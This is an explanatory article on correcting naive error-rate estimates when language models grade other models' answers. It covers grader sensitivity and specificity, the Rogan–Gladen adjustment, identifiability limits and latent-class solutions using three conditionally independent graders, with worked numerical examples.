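# Estimating a language model's error rate from other models' grades

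## The problem: measuring errors with a grader that also makes them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can produce answers much faster than people can check them, so researchers and companies often have a second model grade the answers. Suppose the grader marks 160 of 1,000 answers wrong, and someone reports an error rate of 16%. The grader will have passed some wrong answers and marked some right ones wrong, so the true error rate is 16% only if it made equal numbers of these two mistakes.

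The *graded model* is the model whose answers are being checked. The *grader* (many papers say "judge") is the model that marks them, and each of its marks, right or wrong, is a *verdict*. The *error rate*, *e*, is the share of the graded model's answers that are truly wrong, and accuracy is 1 − *e*. The reported 16% is a *naive estimate*, which is the share of answers that a grader, or a majority of graders, marks wrong, with no correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting the grader's raw share as common practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) adds that people often treat such raw shares as direct measurements of how good a model is.

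Estimating the error rate over many answers is easier than identifying the wrong ones. Suppose the evaluator knew that the grader marks 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones as wrong. A short formula would then correct the observed 16% to the true error rate of 10%, without anyone having to check which of the 160 answers marked wrong actually were.

### Why models mark other models' answers

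A program can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Open-ended answers are harder to mark because a correct explanation of, say, a laboratory procedure can take many forms, and a program that looks for particular words will mark many of them wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes code-based checks as fast and cheap but brittle, and human graders as the standard for quality but slow and expensive. Model graders fall between the two. They scale and can handle free-form text, but they need calibration against human graders.

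*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested language models on scoring essays, biology answers and other open-ended work against a written rubric. In several cases the models matched or beat non-expert people at reproducing expert scores, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human side of the comparison was only a small pilot with three people per task, in which the biology graders took about four hours over 48 items.

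*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to use model graders where no program can verify an answer, and to validate the graders against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator who skips this validation has only the naive estimate.

### The four counts behind a naive estimate

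Here is one way, with invented counts, in which a grader could arrive at 160.

| | Truly wrong | Truly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks wrong | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Grader marks right | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The grader's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the probability that it marks a wrong answer wrong, here 70/100 = 0.70. Its *specificity*, *t*, is the probability that it marks a right answer right, here 810/900 = 0.90. The naive estimate is six points too high because the grader marked 90 right answers wrong but missed only 30 wrong ones. More than half of the 160 flagged answers are right, so they would make a poor list of errors even if the true error rate were known.

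The *Youden index*, *J*, puts both probabilities into one number:

*J* = *s* + *t* − 1

This is the same as *s* − (1 − *t*), the gap between how often the grader marks wrong answers wrong and how often it marks right answers wrong. In the table the gap is 70% − 10%, so *J* = 0.60. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that passes everything (*s* = 0, *t* = 1) and would give any model an error rate of 0%. Fiedler had two language models mark answers to mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and estimated values of *J* from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the grader, the subject and the graded model.

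These definitions treat a wrong answer as the event to detect, as a medical test treats disease. **Many papers use the reverse convention**, which swaps the meanings of "sensitivity" and "specificity". Lee and colleagues define sensitivity as the probability that the grader marks a correct answer correct, which is specificity here. By contrast, the formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) for converting a tolerable failure rate into a tolerable rate of failing verdicts only works if failure is the positive event. A sensitivity of 0.9 in one paper may therefore be a specificity of 0.9 in another. *J* is the same under both conventions because swapping *s* and *t* doesn't change it.

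Filling in such a table for a real grader requires *reference labels*, which are marks from a human expert or an answer key that the evaluator treats as the truth. Dev and colleagues warn that human graders err too (and people can disagree about what counts as wrong). If the reference labels contain errors, some of those errors are counted as the grader's. For example, Hui and Walter (1980) note in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that when researchers took the physician's diagnosis as correct, early computer diagnosis looked less accurate than it was.

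A *calibration set* consists of answers with both verdicts and reference labels, which an evaluator can use to measure *s* and *t*. Its answers may come from another model or another test. A *random audit* is a sample of the graded model's own answers, which the evaluator draws with known probabilities and then labels.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a paper on answering legal questions from statutes, contains a real table of this kind. Two of its authors rated answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with the official answers in front of them, and a language model graded the same answers. The grader agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the answers, but it marked 37.9% wrong, while the humans marked only 28.0% wrong. It marked nearly all the wrong answers as wrong (*s* is about 0.97), but it did the same to 15% of the right ones (*t* = 0.85), including some that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.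 The grader's mistakes cancelled very little, because 10.8% of all answers were right ones that it marked wrong and only 0.9% were wrong ones that it passed.

High agreement limits how far off the naive estimate can be, because the estimate's error cannot exceed the share of answers that the grader misgrades. Within that limit, the agreement rate doesn't determine the size or direction of the bias. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven language models, now old, and two string-matching rules as graders of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Some graders with high percentage agreement gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human scores, and even the best graders were off by up to five points.

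The graders discussed here mark each answer right or wrong. Graders can also score answers on a scale or pick the better of two, and the same problem arises in both cases. For pairwise preferences, Fiedler shows that the share of comparisons a grader awards to one model is related to the share people would award it in exactly the same way as the measured error rate is related to the true one. Lee and colleagues treat rating scales as an extension of the right-or-wrong case.

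### Why more answers do not help

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a grader never faults a right answer. It marks 16% of answers wrong, and all of those are errors it caught:

0.16 = *e* × *s*

That is one equation with two unknowns, the error rate and the share of errors the grader catches. It fits an error rate of 16% if the grader catches every error, 20% if it catches 80% of them, or 32% if it catches half.

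Real graders do fault right answers, which adds a third unknown. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the same problem for a single medical observer, where the data supply one proportion but there are three quantities to find. With *t* free as well, the error rate can also lie below 16%, as it does in the table. At the extremes, the same data could come from a model that makes no errors and a grader that faults 16% of its right answers, or from a model that is always wrong and a grader that catches only 16% of its errors.

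A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The error rate is not identifiable from one grader's verdicts alone, because every rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with the verdicts and the assumptions. The set of compatible values is called the *identified set*.

This problem differs from sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test questions and shrinks as the number of answers grows. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around 16% runs from about 13.7% to 18.3%. With 100,000 answers and the same share marked wrong, it runs from about 15.8% to 16.2%. If the table holds the true proportions, the model's error rate is 10%, which is outside both intervals. The larger test makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number, because the interval shows only how precisely the test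 estimates the grader's rate of marking answers wrong.

Adding graders does not solve the problem by itself either, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. However many graders there are and whatever verdicts they give, every pattern of verdicts could be exactly as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The verdicts would then carry no information about the truth, and every error rate from 0 to 100% would fit the data perfectly. The data cannot rule this case out, so the evaluator needs some other reason to do so.

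They also derive a consequence for confidence intervals. If a method's 95% intervals contain the true error rate at least 95% of the time even when the graders might be uninformative, the method must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, however many answers the graders mark. Anyone who reports a narrower interval has assumed something about the graders or used outside information such as reference labels.

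### Medical tests and disagreeing doctors

Epidemiologists worked on this problem decades before people began grading language models. They call a test that they treat as error-free a gold standard, and often they don't have one. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Expert microscopy is the established standard for judging new malaria tests, but *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that the accuracy of the individual microscopist is usually unknown. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. For a language model, the corresponding naive estimate of the error rate is the share of its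 answers that the grader marks wrong.

Another line of work started from clinicians who disagree about the same patients. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a way to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true state, and studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. At least one reader saw it in 179 of the men, and all three saw it in 34. The estimated prevalence is therefore 10.6% if one reader is enough, 4.5% by majority vote and 2.0% if all three must agree, and no rule for counting votes is guaranteed to be right.

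Statisticians analyse such data with a *latent class model*, in which each reader's verdict depends on an unobserved true state. With three or more readers, such a model can estimate every reader's error rates and the prevalence of the disease, but this requires an assumption about how the readers' mistakes are related.

### Conditional independence

The usual assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that among wrong answers, knowing one grader's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same is true among right answers. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for a cattle disease, explains the idea in terms of belief. If you already know an animal's true status, the result of one test should not change what you expect from the other.

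The word "conditional" matters because accurate graders tend to agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two graders with the sensitivity and specificity in the table each mark 16% of answers wrong. If their mistakes are conditionally independent, the chance that the second marks an answer wrong still rises to 36% when the first has done so. This agreement is harmless because it arises only from the answer being more likely to be wrong.

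The problem is that two graders can make the same mistakes. Each of the two graders misses 30 of the 100 wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second grader will miss about 30% of the answers that the first one missed, so both will pass about nine of them. If they miss exactly the same answers, both will pass all 30. *Error correlation* is the tendency of two graders to misjudge the same answers.

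Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But this assumption often fails, even in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons. Different tests may work in a similar way, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood, or they may all be more likely to miss a mild case than a severe one.

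Both reasons have counterparts among language models. Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption altogether because language models share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data, and because developers train some models on the outputs of others. The counterpart of a mild case is a subtle error. Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers are blatant, and each grader catches 95% of those, while the other half are subtle and each grader catches 45%. Each grader's overall sensitivity is still 0.70, but both graders will now miss the same 15 or so wrong answers, instead of nine, even if their developers built them in completely different ways. An evaluator with no reference labels cannot count those 15, because they are mixed in with the many right answers that both graders passed.

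## What one grader's verdicts reveal

### From the true error rate to the reported one

A grader marks an answer wrong either because it has caught a real error or because it has faulted a right answer. Caught errors make up a share *e* × *s* of all answers, and faulted right answers make up a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*). If *p* is the total share marked wrong, then

*p* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*)

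This is the misclassification equation. For the grader in the earlier table, with *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90, it gives these results:

| True error rate | Errors caught | Right answers faulted | Share marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% | 5% | 40% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Collecting the terms in *e* turns the equation into a straight line:

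*p* = (1 − *t*) + *J*·*e*

The line starts at 10%, this grader's naive estimate for a model that makes no errors, and rises by only 0.6 points for each point of true error, so differences between models shrink. Two models with true error rates of 10% and 50% are 40 points apart, but their naive estimates are 24 points apart. If a developer halves a model's true error rate from 10% to 5%, the estimate falls from 16% to 13%. The better model still gets the lower estimate, provided that the grader has the same *s* and *t* for both models.

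Solving for *e* reverses the process:

*e* = (*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

The numerator is *p* − (1 − *t*), so the formula subtracts the share that the grader would mark wrong even for a perfect model, then divides by *J* to undo the shrinkage. In the example, (0.16 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this adjustment in 1978. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. When the evaluator knows *s* and *t*, the corrected estimate is right on average, whatever the true error rate.

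### Why low error rates come out too high

The naive estimate is too high by the share of right answers that the grader faults, and too low by the share of wrong answers that it misses. A model that rarely errs gives the grader many right answers to fault and few wrong ones to miss, so its error rate comes out too high. For a model that is usually wrong, the misses dominate and the rate comes out too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true error rate is

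(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)]

For the example grader, this crossing point is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. Lee and colleagues use the same numbers in their illustration, with the crossing at an accuracy of 75%. They also show that the bias grows in proportion to the distance from the crossing. For this grader, the bias is 0.4 points for each point of distance, so the estimate is 6 points too high when the true error rate is 10% and 10 points too low when it is 50%.

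The crossing point depends only on the ratio between the rates of the two kinds of mistake. If a grader faults 15% of right answers and misses 3% of wrong ones, roughly as the legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* did, the crossing point is above 80%, and the grader will overstate the error rate of almost any model worth testing. If a lenient grader faults 1% of right answers and misses 30% of wrong ones, the crossing point is about 3%, and the grader will understate the error rate of most models.

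A grader can look unbiased on one set of answers and be several points off on another. An example comes from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), an audit of four language models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. Ravikumar counted a recommendation as a hallucination if the title was not in the catalogue. This can be hard to judge because a model may give a real product under a slightly different name. Ravikumar therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader and checked it against 201 titles labelled by hand.

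The grader disagreed with the human label on 17 of the 78 labelled toys from Amazon, yet the share it marked as missing from the catalogue was only 1.3 percentage points too high. The published figures imply that *s* was about 0.80 and *t* about 0.76, which puts the crossing point, where this grader's mistakes cancel, near 55%. The share of toys missing in the labelled sample happened to be close to that, at 53%.

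The four audited models had naive hallucination rates of 49.3% to 61.0% on the toy catalogue. Ravikumar found that the Rogan–Gladen correction widened the range to 44.4–65.4%, increasing the gap between the best and worst models from about 12 percentage points to 21. The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on all four models, but Ravikumar reports no evidence for this.

Choosing a different grader changes the estimate much more than that correction does. A common text-matching rule, when run over the whole Amazon catalogue, accepts a long invented title if it contains all the words of some catalogue entry. On the toys in the validation sample, this rule would have given a hallucination rate of 6.2%. The human labels, weighted to represent all the toys in the pool, gave 51.1%.

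### One proportion, three unknowns

The correction needs *s* and *t*, which one grader's verdicts don't supply. The observed 16% fits every row below:

| True error rate | *s* | *t* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 0.84 | depends on *s* |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.16 | any value | depends on *t* |

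Every error rate in between has a row like this. Suppose a useless grader marks 16% of wrong answers and 16% of right answers as wrong. For any error rate *e* and a small number *d* (up to 0.16), we can raise the share of wrong answers marked wrong by (1 − *e*)*d* and lower the share of right answers marked wrong by *e*·*d*. The two changes cancel, so the total share marked wrong stays at 16%, but the grader now has a Youden index of *d*.

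The general proof by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer relied on the possibility that the graders are worthless. With one grader, every error rate from 0 to 100% remains in the identified set even if we rule out that possibility by assuming the grader is better than chance.

Knowing only one of the two probabilities helps on one side. If the evaluator knows that *s* = 0.70 but knows nothing about *t*, the error rate can be at most about 23%, since at any higher rate the caught errors alone would exceed 16% of the answers. It could still be zero. If the evaluator instead knows that *t* = 0.90, the error rate must be at least 6.7%, because false alarms cannot account for all the answers marked wrong, but it could be as high as 100%. (Minimum values for *s* and *t* also give bounds, which a later section works out.)

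### Graders close to chance

Suppose the evaluator has values for both *s* and *t*, but they are slightly off. For the example grader, the resulting error is tolerable. If the true specificity is 0.90 but the evaluator thinks it is 0.88 or 0.92, the corrected estimate is 6.9% or 12.9%, respectively, instead of 10%.

The estimate is much more sensitive to such mistakes when the grader is weaker. A grader that catches only 20% of errors and faults 10% of right answers has *J* = 0.10, and it marks 11% of the same model's answers wrong. If the specificity is off by the same two points, the formula gives −12.5% or 25%, depending on the direction of the mistake. The numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in it. When *J* is zero, the line is flat because the grader marks the same share of answers wrong whatever the model's error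 rate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The effect of chance variation in the test questions also grows as *J* shrinks. Chen, Lu and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected estimate divides by *J*², so the formula for its standard error divides by *J*. With 1,000 answers, and with *s* and *t* known perfectly, the 95% interval is about ±4 points for the grader with *J* = 0.60 and about ±19 points for the one with *J* = 0.10. The weaker grader would have to mark roughly 26,000 answers to get an interval as narrow as the better one's.

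An evaluator who has to estimate *s* and *t* from labelled answers also needs many more labels when the grader is weak. For graders with *s* = *t*, Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate has less bias than the naive one once the calibration set exceeds a threshold size. That threshold is about 40 times higher at *J* = 0.1 than at *J* = 0.8.

Real graders can be weak. Fiedler's estimates for mathematics and biology questions went as low as 0.09, and judging research ideas appears to be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that human experts would match its labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Every other model they tested scored within the range that guessing would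 produce, with the lowest at about 41%.

For a choice between two options, a grader that is equally accurate whichever option is better has a Youden index of *J* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 60% gives a *J* of 0.20. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so *J* could be between 0 and 0.4. An evaluator who used Fable 5 to estimate how often one model's proposals beat another's would have to divide by *J*, so the estimate would be very uncertain.

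These scores may understate how good the models are, because the labels are also unreliable. Researchers initially agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then keeping only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. But noisy labels cannot explain why some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals.

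### Estimates below zero

An impossible estimate doesn't always mean that the grader is weak. Ravikumar also corrected the hallucination rates for films from the MovieLens catalogue, and three of the four came out below zero. Ravikumar's explanation is that specificity rested on only three labels, since just three of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue. (Ravikumar counts a title in the catalogue as the positive case, so this "specificity" is *s* here.)

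Three labels are far too few to measure *s*, but they can't have made the estimates negative. As long as *J* is positive, the sign depends only on the numerator, *p* − (1 − *t*), which doesn't contain *s*. The published figures imply that the grader caught all three missing films and that its only mistake was marking one of the 40 films in the catalogue as missing, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Subtracting 2.5 points from the naive hallucination rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% leaves three of them negative, even though *J* for this grader would be about 0.98.

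The 2.5% is probably too high. Ravikumar chose which films to label partly based on an earlier judgement of whether they were in the catalogue. The grader marked about 9% of the labelled films as missing, but at most 2.7% of any model's recommendations. Because the sample has too many flagged films, it probably has too many false alarms as well.

When errors are this rare, a false-alarm rate that is off by a point or two can throw the estimate off by more than the true error rate. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1, the limits of a possible rate. The uncut estimate is still worth checking, because a clearly negative one suggests that the false-alarm rate is wrong for these answers. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

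### Two graders that agree

It is tempting to check a grader by running a second one and seeing how often they agree. Here are two invented cases in which the graders agree on 900 of 1,000 answers. The graded model has an error rate of 10% in this one:

| | Truly wrong | Truly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark wrong | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Graders disagree | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Both graders mark right | 20 | 770 | 790 |
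| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

And here it has an error rate of 40%:

| | Truly wrong | Truly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark wrong | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Graders disagree | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Both graders mark right | 228 | 562 | 790 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the disagreements split evenly, each grader marks 160 answers wrong in each case. An evaluator without reference labels sees only the "Total" column, which is identical in the two tables. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that adjusts for chance, uses only those totals, so it is also the same in both cases, at about 0.63. Yet among the answers that both graders passed, 2.5% are wrong in the 10% case and 29% are wrong in the 40% case.

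Disagreement between two graders is more informative than agreement, because whenever they disagree about an answer, one of them must be mistaken. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers, they have made at least 100 mistakes between them, so their average misgrading rate is at least 5%. Low agreement can therefore prove that graders are inaccurate, but graders who agree often may still be inaccurate.

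Reviewers who agree more often can still make more mistakes, as a study of scientific peer review found. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals, written by human reviewers and by three language models. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, but the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The overlap includes valid criticisms, so it doesn't measure how often the models shared a mistake. Still, someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly ranked the AI reviewers above the top-rated human reviewers on correctness.

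## Solving for the error rate with three independent graders

In the two invented cases with identical totals, the graders share mistakes. In the 10% case, both graders pass the same 20 of the 100 wrong answers, but we would expect about nine if their mistakes were independent. An evaluator who assumes conditional independence can therefore rule out both cases.

Each grader marks 16% of the answers wrong, and both mark the same answer wrong 11% of the time. If the graders are also better than chance, these figures narrow the error rate to between 10.7% and 23.3%. The error rate is 23.3% if neither grader marks a right answer wrong, because then *e* × *s* = 0.16 and *e* × *s*² = 0.11, which gives *s* = 0.69 and *e* = 0.233. It is 10.7% if neither grader misses a wrong answer.

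### Counting proportions and unknowns

Two graders can't narrow the range to a single value because they give too few numbers. Each answer receives one of four pairs of verdicts, and the four shares add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. The five unknowns are the error rate and each grader's *s* and *t*. A third grader raises the number of possible verdict combinations to eight, which gives seven free shares for seven unknowns.

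| Design | Observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1 | 3 |
| Two graders | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders | 15 | 9 |
| Two graders, two graded models | 6 | 6 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) uses the same count to explain which combinations of medical tests can work. The count assumes conditional independence, without which the unknowns would again outnumber the proportions.

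### Deriving the solution

Give each verdict the value 1 if the grader marks the answer wrong and 0 if it marks the answer right, and let *p*ⱼ be the share of answers that grader *j* marks wrong. The *covariance* of two graders' verdicts is the share of answers that both mark wrong, minus the share that both would mark wrong if their verdicts were unrelated:

*c*ⱼₖ = (share both mark wrong) − *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ

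Under conditional independence, two graders' verdicts are related only because both depend on whether the answer is wrong. Let *W* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Being wrong raises an answer's chance of a "wrong" verdict from grader *j* by *J*ⱼ, so we can write the verdict as

verdict − *p*ⱼ = *J*ⱼ(*W* − *e*) + noise

The noise averages zero among wrong answers and also among right ones. Now multiply the expressions for two graders and average over all answers. Because the graders' noise is independent, every term that contains noise averages to zero. What is left is *J*ⱼ*J*ₖ times the average of (*W* − *e*)², which is *e*(1 − *e*). Writing *v* for *e*(1 − *e*),

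*c*ⱼₖ = *v*·*J*ⱼ·*J*ₖ

Multiplying the expressions for all three graders gives the *third central moment*, *T*:

*T* = *v*(1 − 2*e*)·*J*₁·*J*₂·*J*₃

An evaluator can compute *T* from the verdicts alone by taking the share of answers that all three graders mark wrong and subtracting *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, *p*₁*c*₂₃, *p*₂*c*₁₃ and *p*₃*c*₁₂.

The three covariances and *T* make four equations in four unknowns, *e* and the three Youden indices. Squaring *T* and dividing by the product of the covariances removes all the Youden indices at once:

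*r* = *T*² / (*c*₁₂·*c*₁₃·*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2*e*)² / *v*

Since (1 − 2*e*)² equals 1 − 4*v*, this becomes *r* = 1/*v* − 4, so

*v* = 1 / (*r* + 4)

The error rate then satisfies *e*(1 − *e*) = *v*, which has the solutions *e* = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4*v*). If all three graders are better than chance, *T* is positive when the error rate is below 50% and negative when it is above, so the sign of *T* determines which solution to take.

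The solution also gives each grader's accuracy. For the first grader, *J*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/(*v*·*c*₂₃), and the formulas for the other two follow the same pattern. Then *t*ⱼ = 1 − *p*ⱼ + *e*·*J*ⱼ, and *s*ⱼ = *J*ⱼ + 1 − *t*ⱼ.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives this derivation for language models that judge whether AI agents completed their tasks. The paper counts success as the positive event, so its *s* and *t* are the reverse of those here. It also states the result for groups of answers that share an observed feature, such as length. An evaluator can then solve for each group's error rate and average the results, and the graders' mistakes need to be independent only within each group.

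The idea is older than language-model graders. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives an equivalent solution for three or more classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The solution combines all the pairs and triples of classifiers into one estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose three graders mark the same 1,000 answers, with these results:

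| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 119 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 56 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 63 |
| wrong | right | right | 72 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 42 |
| right | wrong | right | 63 |
| right | right | wrong | 126 |
| right | right | right | 459 |

The graders mark 31%, 28% and 35% of the answers wrong. The first two both mark 175 answers wrong, so *c*₁₂ = 0.175 − 0.31 × 0.28 = 0.0882. In the same way, *c*₁₃ = 0.0735 and *c*₂₃ = 0.063, and the formula for *T* gives 0.01764. Then

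*r* = 0.01764² / (0.0882 × 0.0735 × 0.063) = 0.762

and *v* = 1/4.762 = 0.21. The two numbers that satisfy *e*(1 − *e*) = 0.21 are 0.30 and 0.70. *T* is positive, so if the graders are better than chance, the error rate is 30%. Their Youden indices are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first grader has *s* = 0.80 and *t* = 0.90, the second has *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90, and the third has *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.80.

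A majority of the graders marks 280 answers wrong, so the naive estimate is 28%, two points below the true error rate of 30%. The estimate is this close because the majority's mistakes cancel out at an error rate of about 21%, which is fairly close to 30%. If the same graders marked a model with an error rate of 5%, the majority would mark about 8.5% of its answers wrong, but the three-grader solution would still be right on average in a large enough test.

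This estimate is less precise than one made with reference labels. Jaffe and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, which is the best possible rate even with reference labels, but the error itself is larger. For the three graders above, the 95% interval with 1,000 answers is about ±6 points. It would be about ±4 points using the first grader alone if the evaluator already knew that grader's *s* and *t*, and about ±3 with reference labels for all 1,000 answers. The three graders would have to mark about 4,700 answers to match the precision of those 1,000 labels.

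### The mirror solution

The 70% that the example discarded fits the verdicts exactly as well as 30% does. Suppose 70% of the answers are wrong and the first grader marks only 10% of the wrong answers wrong, along with 80% of the right ones. It would then mark 0.07 + 0.24 = 31% of all answers wrong, as observed. In general, swapping "wrong" and "right" turns any solution into another one:

| | Solution | Mirror solution |
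|---|---|---|
| Error rate | *e* | 1 − *e* |
| Sensitivity | *s* | 1 − *t* |
| Specificity | *t* | 1 − *s* |
| Youden index | *J* | −*J* |

More data cannot remove this ambiguity, because both solutions predict the same frequency for every pattern of verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) proves in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* that three independent graders leave exactly these two solutions.

To choose between the two solutions, the evaluator needs one more fact about the graders or the graded model. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half the graders are better than chance. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which the graders' sensitivities and specificities have the larger sum. Knowing that a particular grader is better than chance would also be enough, since all the Youden indices change sign together. The evaluator could instead rely on knowing that the model is right more often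 than wrong. For a model with an error rate of 5%, the other solution is 95%, and few evaluators would doubt which is correct.

The choice is harder near 50%, and it can be wrong. NTQR's *The Exact, Algebraic Solution for Error Independent Binary Classifiers*, from the documentation for a software package that implements the method, contains a simulation in which 45% of the items belong to the first category and all three classifiers are worse than chance. The algebra recovers the true values exactly, but it also gives a mirror solution of 55% in which all three are better than chance. Both Jaffe and colleagues' assumption and Corrada-Emmanuel's rule would select the mirror solution. Language models used as graders could also be worse than chance if a model's wrong answers were more persuasive than its right ones.

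### More than two categories

Some marking schemes have more than two categories, such as right, partly right and wrong. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show when three conditionally independent graders are still enough, building on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Suppose there are *m* true categories, and the three graders can choose among *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ different verdicts. The solution is unique for almost all values of the unknowns, apart from the names of the categories, if

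min(*m*, *k*₁) + min(*m*, *k*₂) + min(*m*, *k*₃) ≥ 2*m* + 2

With two categories and right-or-wrong verdicts, both sides equal 6, so the condition holds. With three categories and three possible verdicts, the left side is 9 and the right side is 8, so it also holds. With three categories but only right-or-wrong verdicts, the left side falls to 6 while the right side stays at 8, so the condition fails.

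Extra graders can make up for coarse verdicts. Two right-or-wrong graders have four possible joint verdicts, so an evaluator can treat them as one grader with four choices. Grouping five such graders as two, two and one gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is enough for three categories. Allman and colleagues show that five right-or-wrong graders are enough for three or four categories, and seven for up to eight.

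Four right-or-wrong graders are not enough for three categories, even though they supply 15 proportions and the model has only 14 unknowns (two for the sizes of the categories and 12 for the graders). Allman and colleagues cite a known result that infinitely many solutions fit. As the 14 unknowns vary, the predicted proportions can move in only 13 independent directions, so some changes in the unknowns don't change the predicted proportions.

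"Almost all values" also allows for exceptions. With two categories and three graders, these occur when the model is always right or always wrong, or when a grader has *J* = 0. If the first grader has *J* = 0, the evaluator effectively has only two graders, *c*₁₂, *c*₁₃ and *T* are all zero, and *r* is zero divided by zero.

A real grader's Youden index is unlikely to be exactly zero, but estimates from a finite test become unreliable well before that point. Halving all three indices divides the covariances by four and *T* by eight, while the random noise in them stays roughly the same.

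### Two graders and two graded models

An evaluator with only two graders can have them grade a second model instead of adding a third grader. Hui and Walter worked out this design for two medical tests and two populations. Each graded model gives three proportions, so there are six in total. If each grader has the same *s* and *t* for both models, there are also six unknowns, namely the two models' error rates and each grader's *s* and *t*.

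Take the first two graders from the worked example and let them mark models A and B:

| | Model A | Model B |
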